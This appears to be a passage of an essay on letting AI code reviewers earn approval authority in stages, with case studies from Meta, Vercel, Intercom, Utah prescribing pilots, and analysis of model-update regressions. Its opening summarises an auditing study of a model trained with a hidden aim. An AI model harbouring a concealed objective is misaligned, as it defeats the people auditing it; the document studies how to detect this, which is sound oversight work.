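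Seeded testing can still help here. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams of researchers to find what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed. Later that year, Anthropic gave a similar task to an AI agent, which found the hidden aim in 13% of its attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the results of many investigations. Much better agents are now available, but the method works for any reviewer and measures how often that reviewer misses a planted defect.

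That miss rate applies only to faults that people knew how to plant. Code review has the same weakness, but a software team can compare its seeded defects with the real ones that later escape and learn how much harder the real ones are to find. If an AI reviewer found the hidden aim in all of 200 different planted cases, the formula would put its miss rate on such cases below 1.5%, but no formula gives its miss rate on a dangerous aim that arose by accident and that nobody has ever seen.

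## Extending authority in stages as live results come in

A good score on known defects justifies a trial on real work. An organisation can limit the risk of that trial by extending the reviewer's authority in stages:

| Stage | What the AI's verdict does | What the team can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Nothing. The team records it, and people review as before. | Which changes the AI passes and people reject, and the reverse |
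| Visible advice | Authors and human reviewers see it, but a person still approves. | Whether its reasons hold up |
| Approval of low-risk items | It replaces human approval for a defined class of changes. | How many defects get through when nobody else looks |
| Wider approval | It replaces human approval for further classes, one at a time. | The same, for each new class |

The team should set the rules for expanding, reducing and stopping the AI's authority before it starts, because after three months of faster merging, few people will want to go back, and every failure will seem to have a special explanation. A team might let the AI approve changes to test files once people have fully re-reviewed 300 of its shadow approvals there and found no more than one serious defect. That would put the share of wrong approvals below about 1.6%. The team might limit the AI to advice again if a later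 sample of 200 contains five or more defects, and stop at once after any leak of customer data.

The rules for extending an AI reviewer's authority should depend on its errors, not on how much it approves. VirtusLab's *Policy-based auto-approval*, a guide for software teams, requires teams to aim for at least 60% of changes to fall in the "Green" class, which qualifies for automatic approval. It treats a monthly check of the classification against human reviews as expected but optional. It seems the check should be required and the target optional, because a target for approvals gives engineers a reason to label doubtful changes as safe, or to split a risky change into pieces that each look harmless.

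### What agreement with people shows

Rewind, a company that backs up other firms' data, tried its AI reviewer on more than 400 repositories for a week before letting any of its approvals count. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, says the company had decided beforehand that people must agree with the AI at least 90% of the time. Over that week and the first week of live use, people agreed with about 99% of the approvals they also reviewed.

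Setting the threshold in advance was sensible, but agreement is a weak measure. Suppose people review 1,000 changes in shadow mode and reject 50 of them. The AI approves all 950 changes that people approved, plus 15 of the 50 they rejected. People agree with 98.4% of the AI's approvals, even though it misses 30% of the defects they caught. A tool that approved every change without reading it would score 95%, well above Rewind's threshold.

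In a shadow trial, the team learns most from the few changes on which the AI and the human reviewer disagree. When the AI passes a change the person rejected, it has probably missed a problem, which the team can study. When the AI rejects a change the person approved, a second person has to decide who was right, and some of these changes will contain defects that the first person missed.

Rewind's tool posted its verdicts where engineers could see them, so some of the agreement may have come from people following the AI. A strict shadow trial hides the verdict until the human reviewer has finished. Showing the verdict is more useful in the advice stage, when engineers can challenge the AI's reasons. Some products now start at that stage. Dash0's *AutoMerge approves your pull requests* describes a tool that starts in a "dry run" and posts its decision only as a comment, as GitHub's Copilot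 does by default.

Corrections at this stage can improve the reviewer, but they can also make it withhold comments it should make. Rewind's engineers mark comments as useful or not, and a manager or technical lead reads a weekly digest and decides which kinds of comment to suppress. Every suppression expires after 90 days unless someone justifies it again. Without that rule, a week of irritated reactions could indefinitely stop the tool from mentioning a class of real problems.

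### How hospitals supervise new doctors

Hospitals have long decided separately whether someone is qualified and what that person may do. StatPearls' *Credentialing*, a reference article for clinicians, explains that credentialing verifies a doctor's identity, training, licence and history, and privileging then authorises the doctor to perform particular procedures. A family doctor with a valid licence still can't insert central lines, which are tubes that run into a large vein near the heart, without that authorisation.

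New privileges usually come with supervision. An experienced colleague, known as a proctor, might watch a newly trained vascular surgeon's first 5 to 15 operations. The hospital is supposed to decide beforehand which skills the proctor will assess, how long the supervision will last and what happens if the surgeon fails. After that, it reviews each doctor's privileges every two years. It may add procedures the doctor has since learned, or remove ones the doctor can no longer perform safely because of age or illness.

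Fifteen operations without a failure are weak statistical evidence, since by the zero-failure formula they show only that the failure rate is below about 18%. Hospitals can accept so few because the proctor sees how the surgeon works as well as how the patient fares, and because the surgeon has already had years of supervised training. A software team can't rely on either as much with a model, but it can collect hundreds of supervised reviews in a week.

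The narrow scope of a surgeon's privilege carries over to AI reviewers better than the number of cases. A nurse who gets a midnight call from a general surgeon wanting to repair an aortic aneurysm can look up whether that surgeon has the privilege. Copilot's file-path limits enforce this kind of restriction automatically. But few software teams set a date when an AI's permission expires unless someone renews it.

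### Switching rules from factory inspection

Manufacturers have worked out the rules for moving between levels of scrutiny in more detail. ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting goods by sampling, is for buyers who receive a long series of batches from the same supplier. The buyer inspects a sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a permitted number of defects. Inspection can be normal, tightened or reduced, and the standard's 1999 edition gives these rules for switching:

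| Current inspection | Next step | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | Two batches fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened | Normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Normal | Reduced | The "switching score" reaches 30, production is steady and the authority in charge agrees |
| Reduced | Normal | One batch fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened | Stop accepting | Five batches in total fail during a spell of tightened inspection |

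The switching score starts at zero and resets to zero after a failed batch. If at most one defect is allowed in the sample, each batch that passes adds two points. If more are allowed, a batch adds three points, but only if it would also have passed at the next stricter quality level; otherwise the score resets to zero. A supplier needs 10 to 15 good batches in a row to get reduced inspection, and loses it after one bad batch.

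Bad luck alone is fairly unlikely to trigger the rule for tightening inspection. If 5% of a supplier's batches fail, the chance of two or more failures in a given five is about 2%. At a 30% failure rate, the chance is 47%, so a poor supplier rarely stays on normal inspection for long.

A software team could treat each week's AI approvals as a batch and have people re-review a sample. The sample would shrink after good weeks and grow after bad ones, and after five failures under tightened inspection the team would stop accepting the AI's approvals. The condition about steady production also applies, so a team that starts sending the AI a new kind of change should return to normal inspection, because the good weeks involved different kinds of changes.

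### How Meta approves changes automatically

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged system on a much larger scale. Risk Aware Diff Auto Review (RADAR) has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, handling as many as 25,000 in a day. Meta built it because changes per developer had risen 51% in a year, while the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

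Most changes must pass several checks. Fixed rules first exclude certain code, including open-source code and code subject to US financial reporting law. A machine learning model, the Diff Risk Score, then estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a serious fault in a live service. Meta sets the limits as percentiles, so P5 admits only the safest 5% of changes and P50 admits the safest half. Finally, a language model reads the code and must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any change that shows a sign of risk goes to a person.

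How much RADAR may do without people depends on who or what wrote the change. Many automated changes at Meta come from runbooks, which are prewritten prompts that tell an AI agent how to do one kind of job. To qualify for automatic merging, a runbook must go 60 days with no incidents, few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers, and have a minimum number of changes merged in that time. Meta normally limits runbooks to P20 but relaxes the limit to P50 for those with strong safety records, and it permanently blocks some that have caused incidents.

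Each runbook also has a daily cap, from 10 changes up to 2,000 for those with a long safe record. The cap limits the damage a fault can do before anyone notices it. If that takes three days, there are up to 30 bad changes to undo under a cap of 10, and up to 6,000 under a cap of 2,000. RADAR also waits before merging an approved automated change, so that a person can still reject it.

Human authors face the P5 limit by default, and they need a suitable role and an on-call team. If RADAR verifies a change, its author can merge it immediately and get a human review afterwards. A stricter check can then waive that later review too. Deferred review is a useful stage between advice and full approval because it removes the delay while people still check the AI's verdicts. It suits only changes the team can undo.

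Some organisations within Meta choose looser limits. One effectively skips the risk score for automated changes and relies on the language model's review. Simple edits made by a fixed program, such as reordering imports, can skip the language model too, because engineers have vetted the program.

### Why RADAR's results don't measure its reviewing

Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate. Adams and colleagues state that the comparison is not a causal estimate. Meta selected RADAR's changes for low risk, so they differed from the others before any review.

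Selection alone can produce a large gap. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 1,000 changes would cause 10 incidents, the 100 flagged changes cause six of them, a rate of 6%, and the other 900 cause four, a rate of 0.44%. The unflagged changes' rate is less than a thirteenth of the flagged changes' rate, although nobody has reviewed either group. RADAR often uses stricter limits and adds several exclusions, so selection could account for most or all of the fiftyfold difference.

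The rates also cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't merge, so they aren't quite the error rates of its approvals.

Meta once relaxed a risk limit from P25 to P50. The approval rate reached 60%, and Adams and colleagues found no sign that safety had suffered. But they don't give separate revert and incident rates for the periods before and after, so their figures can't rule out an increase. The most useful figure would be the error rate among changes between the two limits, which the old rule would have sent to a person. A rate for all approvals also includes the safest quarter, so it can hide a problem among the newly admitted changes.

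A runbook's 60-day record is also evidence about the author of the changes, not the reviewer. It shows that the runbook's changes rarely contain defects, but provides very little evidence about the share of defects RADAR misses. The record is therefore a good reason to review that runbook's changes less, but not to trust RADAR with changes from other sources.

The record is imperfect even as evidence about the author, because people reviewed many of the changes behind it. Across all of Meta's runbooks, 41% of changes needed human revisions before merging, so some runbooks may have clean records partly because reviewers fixed their mistakes. The limit on human rejections should exclude the worst of these runbooks, but once people stop reviewing, a runbook no longer works under the conditions in which it earned its record.

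Meta could measure the effect of human review by adding one to a random tenth of the changes that qualify for automatic merging, then comparing defect rates between those changes and the rest. Both groups would start with the same risk, so any difference would come from the extra review.

PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library, has adopted the same idea. In May, PyTorch (2026) published a guide to AI coding that announced a public version of RADAR "predicated on trust of the author". Only maintainers who can already approve changes to the same files would be eligible. The system, GreenLight, now approves maintainers' pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). If GreenLight builds up a good record, much of the credit will belong to these maintainers, who were already trusted to approve such changes when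 a colleague wrote them, and the record won't show how GreenLight would handle a stranger's code.

### Vercel's trial with stopping rules

Vercel, a company that hosts websites, came closer to a fair comparison. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how a language model labels each code change as high or low risk. Changes to payments, authentication or infrastructure are high risk and need a human reviewer. Changes to styling, documentation or tests are usually low risk. The model judges the type of change and doesn't search thoroughly for defects, so its approval is weaker evidence that the code is sound than a clean report from a thorough search.

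The trial had three phases. In the first, the labels had no effect, and Vercel spent about three weeks adjusting the model's instructions until the labels were accurate enough. In the second, the model posted its label and reasons on every pull request, and engineers could report mistakes. In the third, a low-risk label counted as approval, though authors could still ask for a human review.

Vercel had decided in advance to stop the trial if the revert rate passed 5.1%, three times its usual 1.7%. It would also stop if rollbacks, in which engineers restore an earlier version of the live site, passed 7.2 a week, or if the team came to oppose the system. None of these happened. Engineers merged 671 low-risk changes without a human review and reverted none of them. They reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that people did review, or 0.39%.

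The difference between zero and two could easily be chance. If the unreviewed changes had the same 0.39% revert rate, the chance of no reverts in 671 would be

(1 − 2/513)<sup>671</sup> ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. Even that makes the result look more surprising than it was, because the 0.39% comes from only two reverts. If review made no difference at all, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

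Authors also chose which changes to send for review. They probably asked more often when they were unsure, which would make the reviewed group riskier. The trial is good evidence that Vercel rarely reverts low-risk changes, with or without human review, but it provides little evidence of the model's skill as a reviewer.

The 5.1% limit on reverts was loose for this purpose. It was 13 times the revert rate for reviewed low-risk changes, so the new process could have raised that rate tenfold without reaching the limit. A limit for one class of changes should start from that class's usual error rate rather than the average for the whole repository. Vercel also had a 1% safety threshold for the unreviewed changes, which was much closer to what the trial needed.

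The strongest argument for Vercel's system may be its effect on the review of risky changes. Reviewers' workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. Large high-risk changes waited 9 hours for a first review instead of nearly 25, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Some of those concerns may have been false alarms, but people seem to have reviewed more carefully once they had less to review. Even so, the one rollback that followed an incident involved a change that the model had labelled high risk and a person had approved.

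### What Intercom compared

Intercom, which makes customer service software, began with a pilot in which its AI approved just over 100 pull requests. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that engineers reverted none of them. In the first four weeks of wider use, Intercom released another 497 changes written by Anthropic's Claude and approved by its own system without a human reviewer.

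A pilot of 100 is enough to reveal a severe problem but not a moderate one. Even with no reverts, it can't rule out a true revert rate of nearly 3%. If the true rate were 0.53%, the figure Intercom gives for AI-written code on its servers, a pilot of 100 would finish without a revert 59% of the time.

Intercom compares that 0.53% revert rate with 5.39% for code that people wrote. For the part of the product that runs in users' browsers, the rates are 0.22% and 2.00%. The company treats these figures as support for its AI reviewer, but they compare changes by who wrote the code, not who reviewed it. Agents are involved in over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, while AI alone approves about 19%. People therefore still approve most of the agents' work, so the low revert rate is partly due to human reviewers. The few changes that people write may also be the ones they considered too difficult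 to give to agents.

To compare its AI reviewer with human reviewers, Intercom would need changes of similar difficulty from the same kind of author, some approved by the AI and some by people. The AI doesn't approve large changes, so even then the comparison could cover only small ones.

Other companies report similar results. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports that Customer.io had no production incidents after 500 AI approvals, and North reports no reverts or incidents linked to AI approvals at Rewind. These accounts make it fairly credible that a careful team can let AI approve routine changes without immediate trouble. But companies that tried it and gave up have less reason to write about it, so the failure rate among published trials is probably lower than the true rate.

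### Sampling the clean reports

All these companies judge their systems mainly by reverts and incidents, which count only faults somebody noticed. Adams and colleagues point out that engineers may also fix a fault without declaring an incident, or revert a sound change as a precaution.

To find out what the AI is missing, people have to fully review a random sample of the changes it passed. Suppose they review 200 and find serious defects in three. The estimated share of passed changes with serious defects is 1.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 4.3%. If they review 1,000 and find serious defects in 15, the estimate is the same but the interval narrows to 0.8% to 2.5%.

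The width of the interval depends on how many changes people examine, and hardly at all on how many the AI approved. It therefore makes more sense to base the sample size on how precise the estimate must be than to re-review a fixed percentage of approvals. At Meta's peak of 25,000 reviews a day, a 10% sample could mean thousands of extra human reviews daily. At the same rate, a team with 40 AI approvals a week would re-review only four, and would take nearly a year to reach 200.

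People can also use the sample to estimate the miss rate if they check the changes the AI flags. Suppose the AI passes 900 of 1,000 changes and flags 100, and people confirm that 50 of the flagged changes are defective. If 1.5% of the passed changes in the sample are defective too, the AI missed an estimated 13.5 of 63.5 defects, or 21%. With only 200 changes in the sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 44%. Live sampling is a slow way to measure the miss rate when defects are rare, so tests on known defects remain useful after the AI starts approving real changes.

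When the AI approves a mix of safe and risky changes, checking a random sample wastes effort on the safe ones. In a month with 900 documentation edits and 100 changes to payment code, a random sample of 200 would include only about 20 payment changes. The team could instead check 100 documentation edits and all 100 payment changes. If it found no defective edits and four defective payment changes, the estimated defect rate for the whole month would be 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 4%, or 0.4%. More usefully, the team would know that the problem was in the payment code, and could withdraw the AI's authority to approve payment changes while letting it continue to approve documentation edits.

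The people who check the sample miss defects too. If they catch only 60% of defects and find three, there were probably about five. They should have more time than an ordinary review allows, and they shouldn't know that the AI has passed the change, or they may check less carefully. A program should choose the sample, since authors tend to volunteer their better work.

The sample in Rewind's quarterly review of the system consists of comments the AI wrote. Reading them can show whether the AI has become less helpful or more pedantic, but it can't reveal defects the AI never commented on.

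### Prescribing by steps in Utah

Utah is extending authority in stages to AI systems that prescribe medicine, where a mistake can be much harder to reverse than a bad code change. In the state's first such scheme, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions under a 12-month agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). A physician has to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can renew that class alone, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore. After that, physicians check a random sample of about 10%.

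Counting each class separately resembles hospital privileging, because good results with one kind of drug don't give the AI authority over another. If the physicians found no errors in 250 renewals, the error rate for that class would probably be below 1.2%. A rarely used class would stay under full supervision longer, which is sensible because the state would know less about it.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the scheme. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

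In October, Utah went further and allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne. Physician review has three stages, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterward until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The pilot lasts a year, Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

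The middle stage works like RADAR's deferred review. The patient can start treatment without waiting, but the review will sometimes find a mistake after treatment has begun. That risk is fairly low here because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The same steps would be reckless for a drug whose first dose could cause serious harm.

If the AI made no errors, 100 patients would put its error rate below about 3%, and 500 would put it below 0.6%. Each step needs a maximum number of errors as well as a number of patients, or the AI will gain authority simply because time passes. Even 500 patients may not include anyone with an unusual condition that the AI mistakes for acne. If one patient in 2,000 has such a condition, there is a 78% chance that the first 500 include none, and the weekly sample would then be the first check that could catch the mistake.

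Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, presumably after examining the patient, so it can mostly rely on the clinician's judgement. Nolla's AI writes new prescriptions, so it has to make that judgement itself. Utah has compensated by limiting Nolla's AI to milder drugs, much as a software team might let an AI approve a new kind of change only where the team can easily undo the result.

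## Carrying a record over when the model changes

A model's track record may not hold after a change. A new version can score higher on average and still miss defects that its predecessor always caught, and so can the same version with a new prompt or tool. By contrast, when an engineer takes a course in database security, her employer keeps relying on her earlier results, because she may have learned to spot new kinds of fault and is unlikely to have forgotten how to spot the old ones.

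### What counts as a change

A track record describes one configuration reviewing one mix of work. Any of these changes can put it out of date:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor replaces the model with its successor |
| Instructions | Someone adds a line asking for shorter answers |
| Tools | The reviewer gains the ability to run code |
| Context | The reviewer sees one repository instead of three |
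| The provider's systems | The vendor sends requests to different servers |
| The work | Developers start using a new AI agent to write code |

Copilot's reviewer has changed in several of these ways this year while keeping its name. In March, GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026) announced a new design. In June, GitHub's *Shape Copilot code review around your team* (2026) introduced a tier that sends pull requests to a different model, and described connections to outside systems such as issue trackers. Customers can't choose the model, because GitHub supplies a "carefully tuned mix of models, prompts, and system behaviors". If the automated workflows behind a review fail, Copilot still reviews the change, but without the features that examine the whole repository. A team that counts Copilot's approvals should find out whether it can approve a change after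 such a limited review.

Copilot also reads its instructions from the branch under review, so teams can try out new instructions before merging them, but an author can edit the instructions used to review her own change. Teams can prevent this by requiring a person to approve any edit to the instruction files.

A change in the work being reviewed is the easiest to overlook because the reviewer stays the same. If developers switch to a better coding agent, the obvious mistakes may disappear while the subtle ones remain. The reviewer could then miss a larger share of the defects, even though there are fewer of them.

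### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose a team runs both versions on the same 100 seeded defects. The old version finds 80 and the new one finds 85, but the new one misses seven that the old one caught:

| | New version catches it | New version misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches it | 73 | 7 | 80 |
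| Old version misses it | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The paired comparison shows that the gain of five in the totals is 12 gains minus seven losses. The team can check what the seven losses have in common. If most involve missing permission checks, the new version shouldn't approve changes to permissions, regardless of its average.

Those seven are also more dangerous than seven defects the old version had always missed. The team may have added automated tests or human checks for the defects the old version missed, but it had no reason to add them for defects the reviewer reliably caught.

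The evidence of improvement is also weak. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would happen about 36% of the time.

Some flips are only run-to-run variation. If 20 of the defects are borderline, and the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching each one on any run, two runs of the same version will produce five negative flips on average. The team should run the old version twice and compare the results before attributing flips to the new version.

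Researchers calculate flip rates in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a study of updates to image recognition models, divides the flips by all cases, which gives 7% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases the old version got right, which gives 8.75%. The second figure is more useful here because it measures how much of the old record no longer holds.

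### How often updates cause them

No study has measured negative flips in code review on a large scale, but Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied a similar kind of judging. They asked successive versions of several models to grade, from 0 to 3, how well passages of text answered search queries, and compared the grades with human ones. The instructions stayed the same throughout. These are the results with the simpler of two prompts, with accuracy averaged over two test sets:

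| Update | Accuracy before and after | Flips as a share of all judgements | Flips as a share of the old version's correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 | 48%, 49% | 2.3% | About 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 | 53%, 58% | 5.7% | About 11% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23%, 38% | 6.7% | About 29% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 58%, 37% | 28.0% | About 48% |

Yu and colleagues describe their rates as shares of the old model's correct judgements, but the figures are consistent only if they are shares of all judgements. GPT-4o mini was right 58% of the time, so losing 28% of its correct judgements would have lowered accuracy by at most 16 points, but accuracy fell by 21. The last column gives the rates converted to shares of the old model's correct judgements.

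Flash Lite is the clearest example of an average hiding losses. Its accuracy rose by five points, but about a ninth of its previously correct judgements became wrong. Llama's figure is worse, but Llama 3 did no better than random guessing among four grades, so many of its correct judgements were probably luck. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini runs and found that the averages barely changed, but individual judgements may still have varied between runs. Noise may therefore account for some of the flips, especially in the smallest update.

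The prompt also affected the flip rate. When the models had to work through a set of questions about each passage, the rate fell from 28.0% to 11.5% for the GPT update but rose from 4.8% to 11.5% for the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5. A flip rate that a vendor measures with its own prompt is therefore a poor substitute for a test with the team's instructions.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tried to separate real changes from noise by asking each version of a model every question ten times. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, both small open models, accuracy on 2,000 exam questions rose by 2.8 points. The new version did reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. The threshold for a reliable change was low enough to count a shift of two answers in ten, which chance can easily produce on a borderline question. But at least half of the changed questions shifted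 by nine or more answers in ten. Randomly swapping the version labels produced as many losses, but this doesn't show that the losses were noise, because a swap turns gains into losses without removing any changes.

Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law. A team that has given a reviewer authority over several kinds of change needs to compare the old and new models separately on each kind.

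Retesting only the cases likely to flip would take less work, but nobody can yet pick them out reliably. Sheng and Lu examined five updates to small open models, all of which raised average accuracy. On one set of programming exercises, each updated model failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 exercises that the old version had solved. Signals such as the new model's confidence predicted flips for some tasks and updates but not for others. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model, which clearly helped in only one of the three examples they describe.

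The size of the average gain doesn't reliably predict the number of negative flips either. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri et al., 2024) found more negative flips in updates with smaller gains, but in Yu's table the Gemini update with the smallest gain had the fewest. A small gain can mean that little changed, or that large gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

A new model's mistakes can also be more severe even when its average score improves. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared two Claude models as authors of code. The newer one passed 77.0% of its tasks, compared with 72.5% for the older one, but the share of its bugs rated most severe was 13.7%, up from 7.1%. These are old models, and writing code is a different job from reviewing it, but a team should still record how serious each flip is.

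### Freezing, retesting and running both versions

The simplest response to an update is to keep using the old version. Its track record still applies as long as the work stays the same, but the vendor may withdraw that version. For example, GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity* carries a notice that several models would be removed from all Copilot products on 1 September 2026.

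A team that freezes its reviewer's model version to protect its track record also gives up improvements. In spring 2026, a bug in Claude Code got past several human and automated reviews. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, when the company later gave two versions of its model the faulty changes and the other repositories needed for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

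A full retest treats the new version as a new reviewer and runs it on the whole set of known defects. Tools can automate part of this. *ReCatcher* (2025) describes one that compares versions of Python-writing models on several aspects of quality. A quick first check runs the new version on only the 80 defects that the old version caught, since only those can become negative flips. If it catches all 80, it probably misses less than 3.7% of similar defects that the old version would catch.

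A retest can be unfair to the new version if the team spent months adjusting the reviewer's instructions to suit the old one. The team may need to adjust them for the new version, then test it on defects they didn't use while making those adjustments.

The third option is to run both versions on live work for a few weeks. If they agree on 960 of 1,000 changes, people need to examine only the other 40 to learn which version is right more often. This comparison won't reveal defects that both versions miss. But if the team requires both versions to approve each change during the overlap, negative flips can't let defects through, because the old version still rejects those changes. In the example with 100 defects, only the eight that both versions missed would pass, though the team would get more false alarms.

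### Counting the old record at a discount

A team can also count the old record but give it less weight than new results. Suppose the old version caught 600 known defects in a row. If its miss rate were m, the chance of that would be (1 − m)<sup>600</sup>. Giving the record a weight of 0.1 means raising this to the power 0.1, which leaves (1 − m)<sup>60</sup>, so the 600 past successes count as 60. Medical statisticians use this method, called a power prior, when they borrow data from earlier trials.

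By the zero-failure formula, 600 successes put the miss rate below 0.5%, and 60 put it below 4.9%. To show a miss rate below 1%, a team needs 299 successes, so a team starting with 60 would have to add 239 new ones. With a weight of 0.5, the old record would count as 300, and the choice of weight alone would let the team meet the target without testing the new version.

The best justification for a weight is how much earlier updates changed the miss rate. If the old version had a miss rate of m on n cases, and updates typically shift the rate by s (the standard deviation of past shifts), the old record is worth about

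m(1 − m) / (m(1 − m)/n + s²)

new cases. With a miss rate of 10%, 600 cases and shifts of three percentage points, that is about 86 cases, a weight of 0.14. With shifts of one point, it is 360 cases, a weight of 0.6. With shifts of three points, even a million old cases would be worth no more than 100 new ones. A fixed weight of 0.1 is therefore far too generous to a very long record.

A team still has to judge how much weight to give the old record, because it will have seen only a few updates and the next may be unlike any of them. On one of Yu's test sets, Qwen's accuracy rose from 27% to 46% and then to 58% over two updates, then fell to 43% with the next. A team that had set its weight after the second update would have had little reason to expect the fall. Teams should at least choose the weight before seeing the new version's results, and drop the old record if those results clearly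 contradict it.

### "Proven in use" and planned changes

Engineers who build safety systems for factories and power plants faced this problem long before AI. IEC 61508, the international standard for such systems, lets them cite a component's operating history as evidence of its reliability, a claim called "proven in use". For software, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) allows the claim only at the two lowest of the standard's four safety levels and requires a description of the previous use. The earlier hardware, configuration and interfaces should closely match the new ones, and the engineers have to analyse any differences. The consultancy Risknowlogy's *Use of Trusted and Verified Software Elements* calls for the exact version, build and configuration.

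*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) uses an invented temperature sensor to show why strict conditions are needed. The sensor's software has run for half a million hours without a failure. The supplier then sells the sensor, with new supporting chips, to a plant where extreme heat is routine. The chips report more errors at once than the software has ever had to handle, and the software's error log overflows. The sensor now fails about every two weeks, whereas the lowest safety level allows roughly one dangerous failure in 11 years.

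The supplier fixes the fault, but the half-million hours don't count towards the repaired version, because they were run on the old version and ended in a failure. The repaired version starts with no record and has to run for about 300,000 hours without a failure to qualify for the lowest level, and ten times as long for the next. (Ladkin puts the confidence at 90%, but the zero-failure formula gives 95%.) The supplier can keep some credit for parts of the program it hasn't changed if it can show that the new parts don't interfere with them. A software team can't keep partial credit for a model in this way, because nobody can show that a new prompt affects only one part of the model's behaviour.

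By these rules, a reviewer that changes every few months would hardly ever be proven in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more practical approach for medical devices that contain AI. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can include a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and their possible effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan can still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), isn't legally binding.

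The proven-in-use rules favor suppliers that leave their software unchanged, while the FDA's plans let a manufacturer change a device in ways agreed with the agency beforehand. The old version's record doesn't carry over under such a plan, since the manufacturer still has to validate each change, but the plan avoids a dispute over which tests would be enough.

A software team could write a similar plan for its reviewer. An update within the same model family might take over approvals if it produces no more than three negative flips on 100 private defects, none of them involving permissions. A new tool or a new kind of code would send the reviewer back to shadow mode. Unlike a device manufacturer, though, a team that rents its reviewer doesn't control the changes, so the plan works only if the vendor announces updates or lets customers choose when to accept them.

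### Changes nobody announced

Sometimes the vendor doesn't know that its model's behaviour has changed. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse while the model versions stayed the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that one fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

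Another fault occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's choices.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It didn't start investigating until late in the month. Its own tests hadn't detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

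Something similar happened in spring 2026, this time through changes to Claude Code. Anthropic told users that it had lowered the default effort level, but it didn't know that a bug was making Claude forget its earlier reasoning. It also added an instruction limiting the length of Claude's messages. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but broader tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation. Customers who used the model directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so two teams using the same model version could have had different experiences.

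A team can watch for such changes by giving the reviewer the same small set of known defects every day. These should be defects it always catches, so that a miss stands out. This will quickly reveal a fault that affects every request, but not a rare one. If a fault hits 0.8% of requests at random, there is a 45% chance that it affects none of the cases in a daily run of 100. The routing fault was even harder to detect this way, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so a few users got many bad answers while most got none.

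When a vendor publishes the dates of a fault, the team can re-review the changes approved during that period, provided it recorded which configuration reviewed each change and when.

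## Adding a second reviewer

An organisation that finds one clean report too weak can ask for a second. Many software teams require two approvals for some changes, and an AI reviewer can now supply one of them. The second report adds less if the two reviewers tend to miss the same things.

### When agreement is evidence

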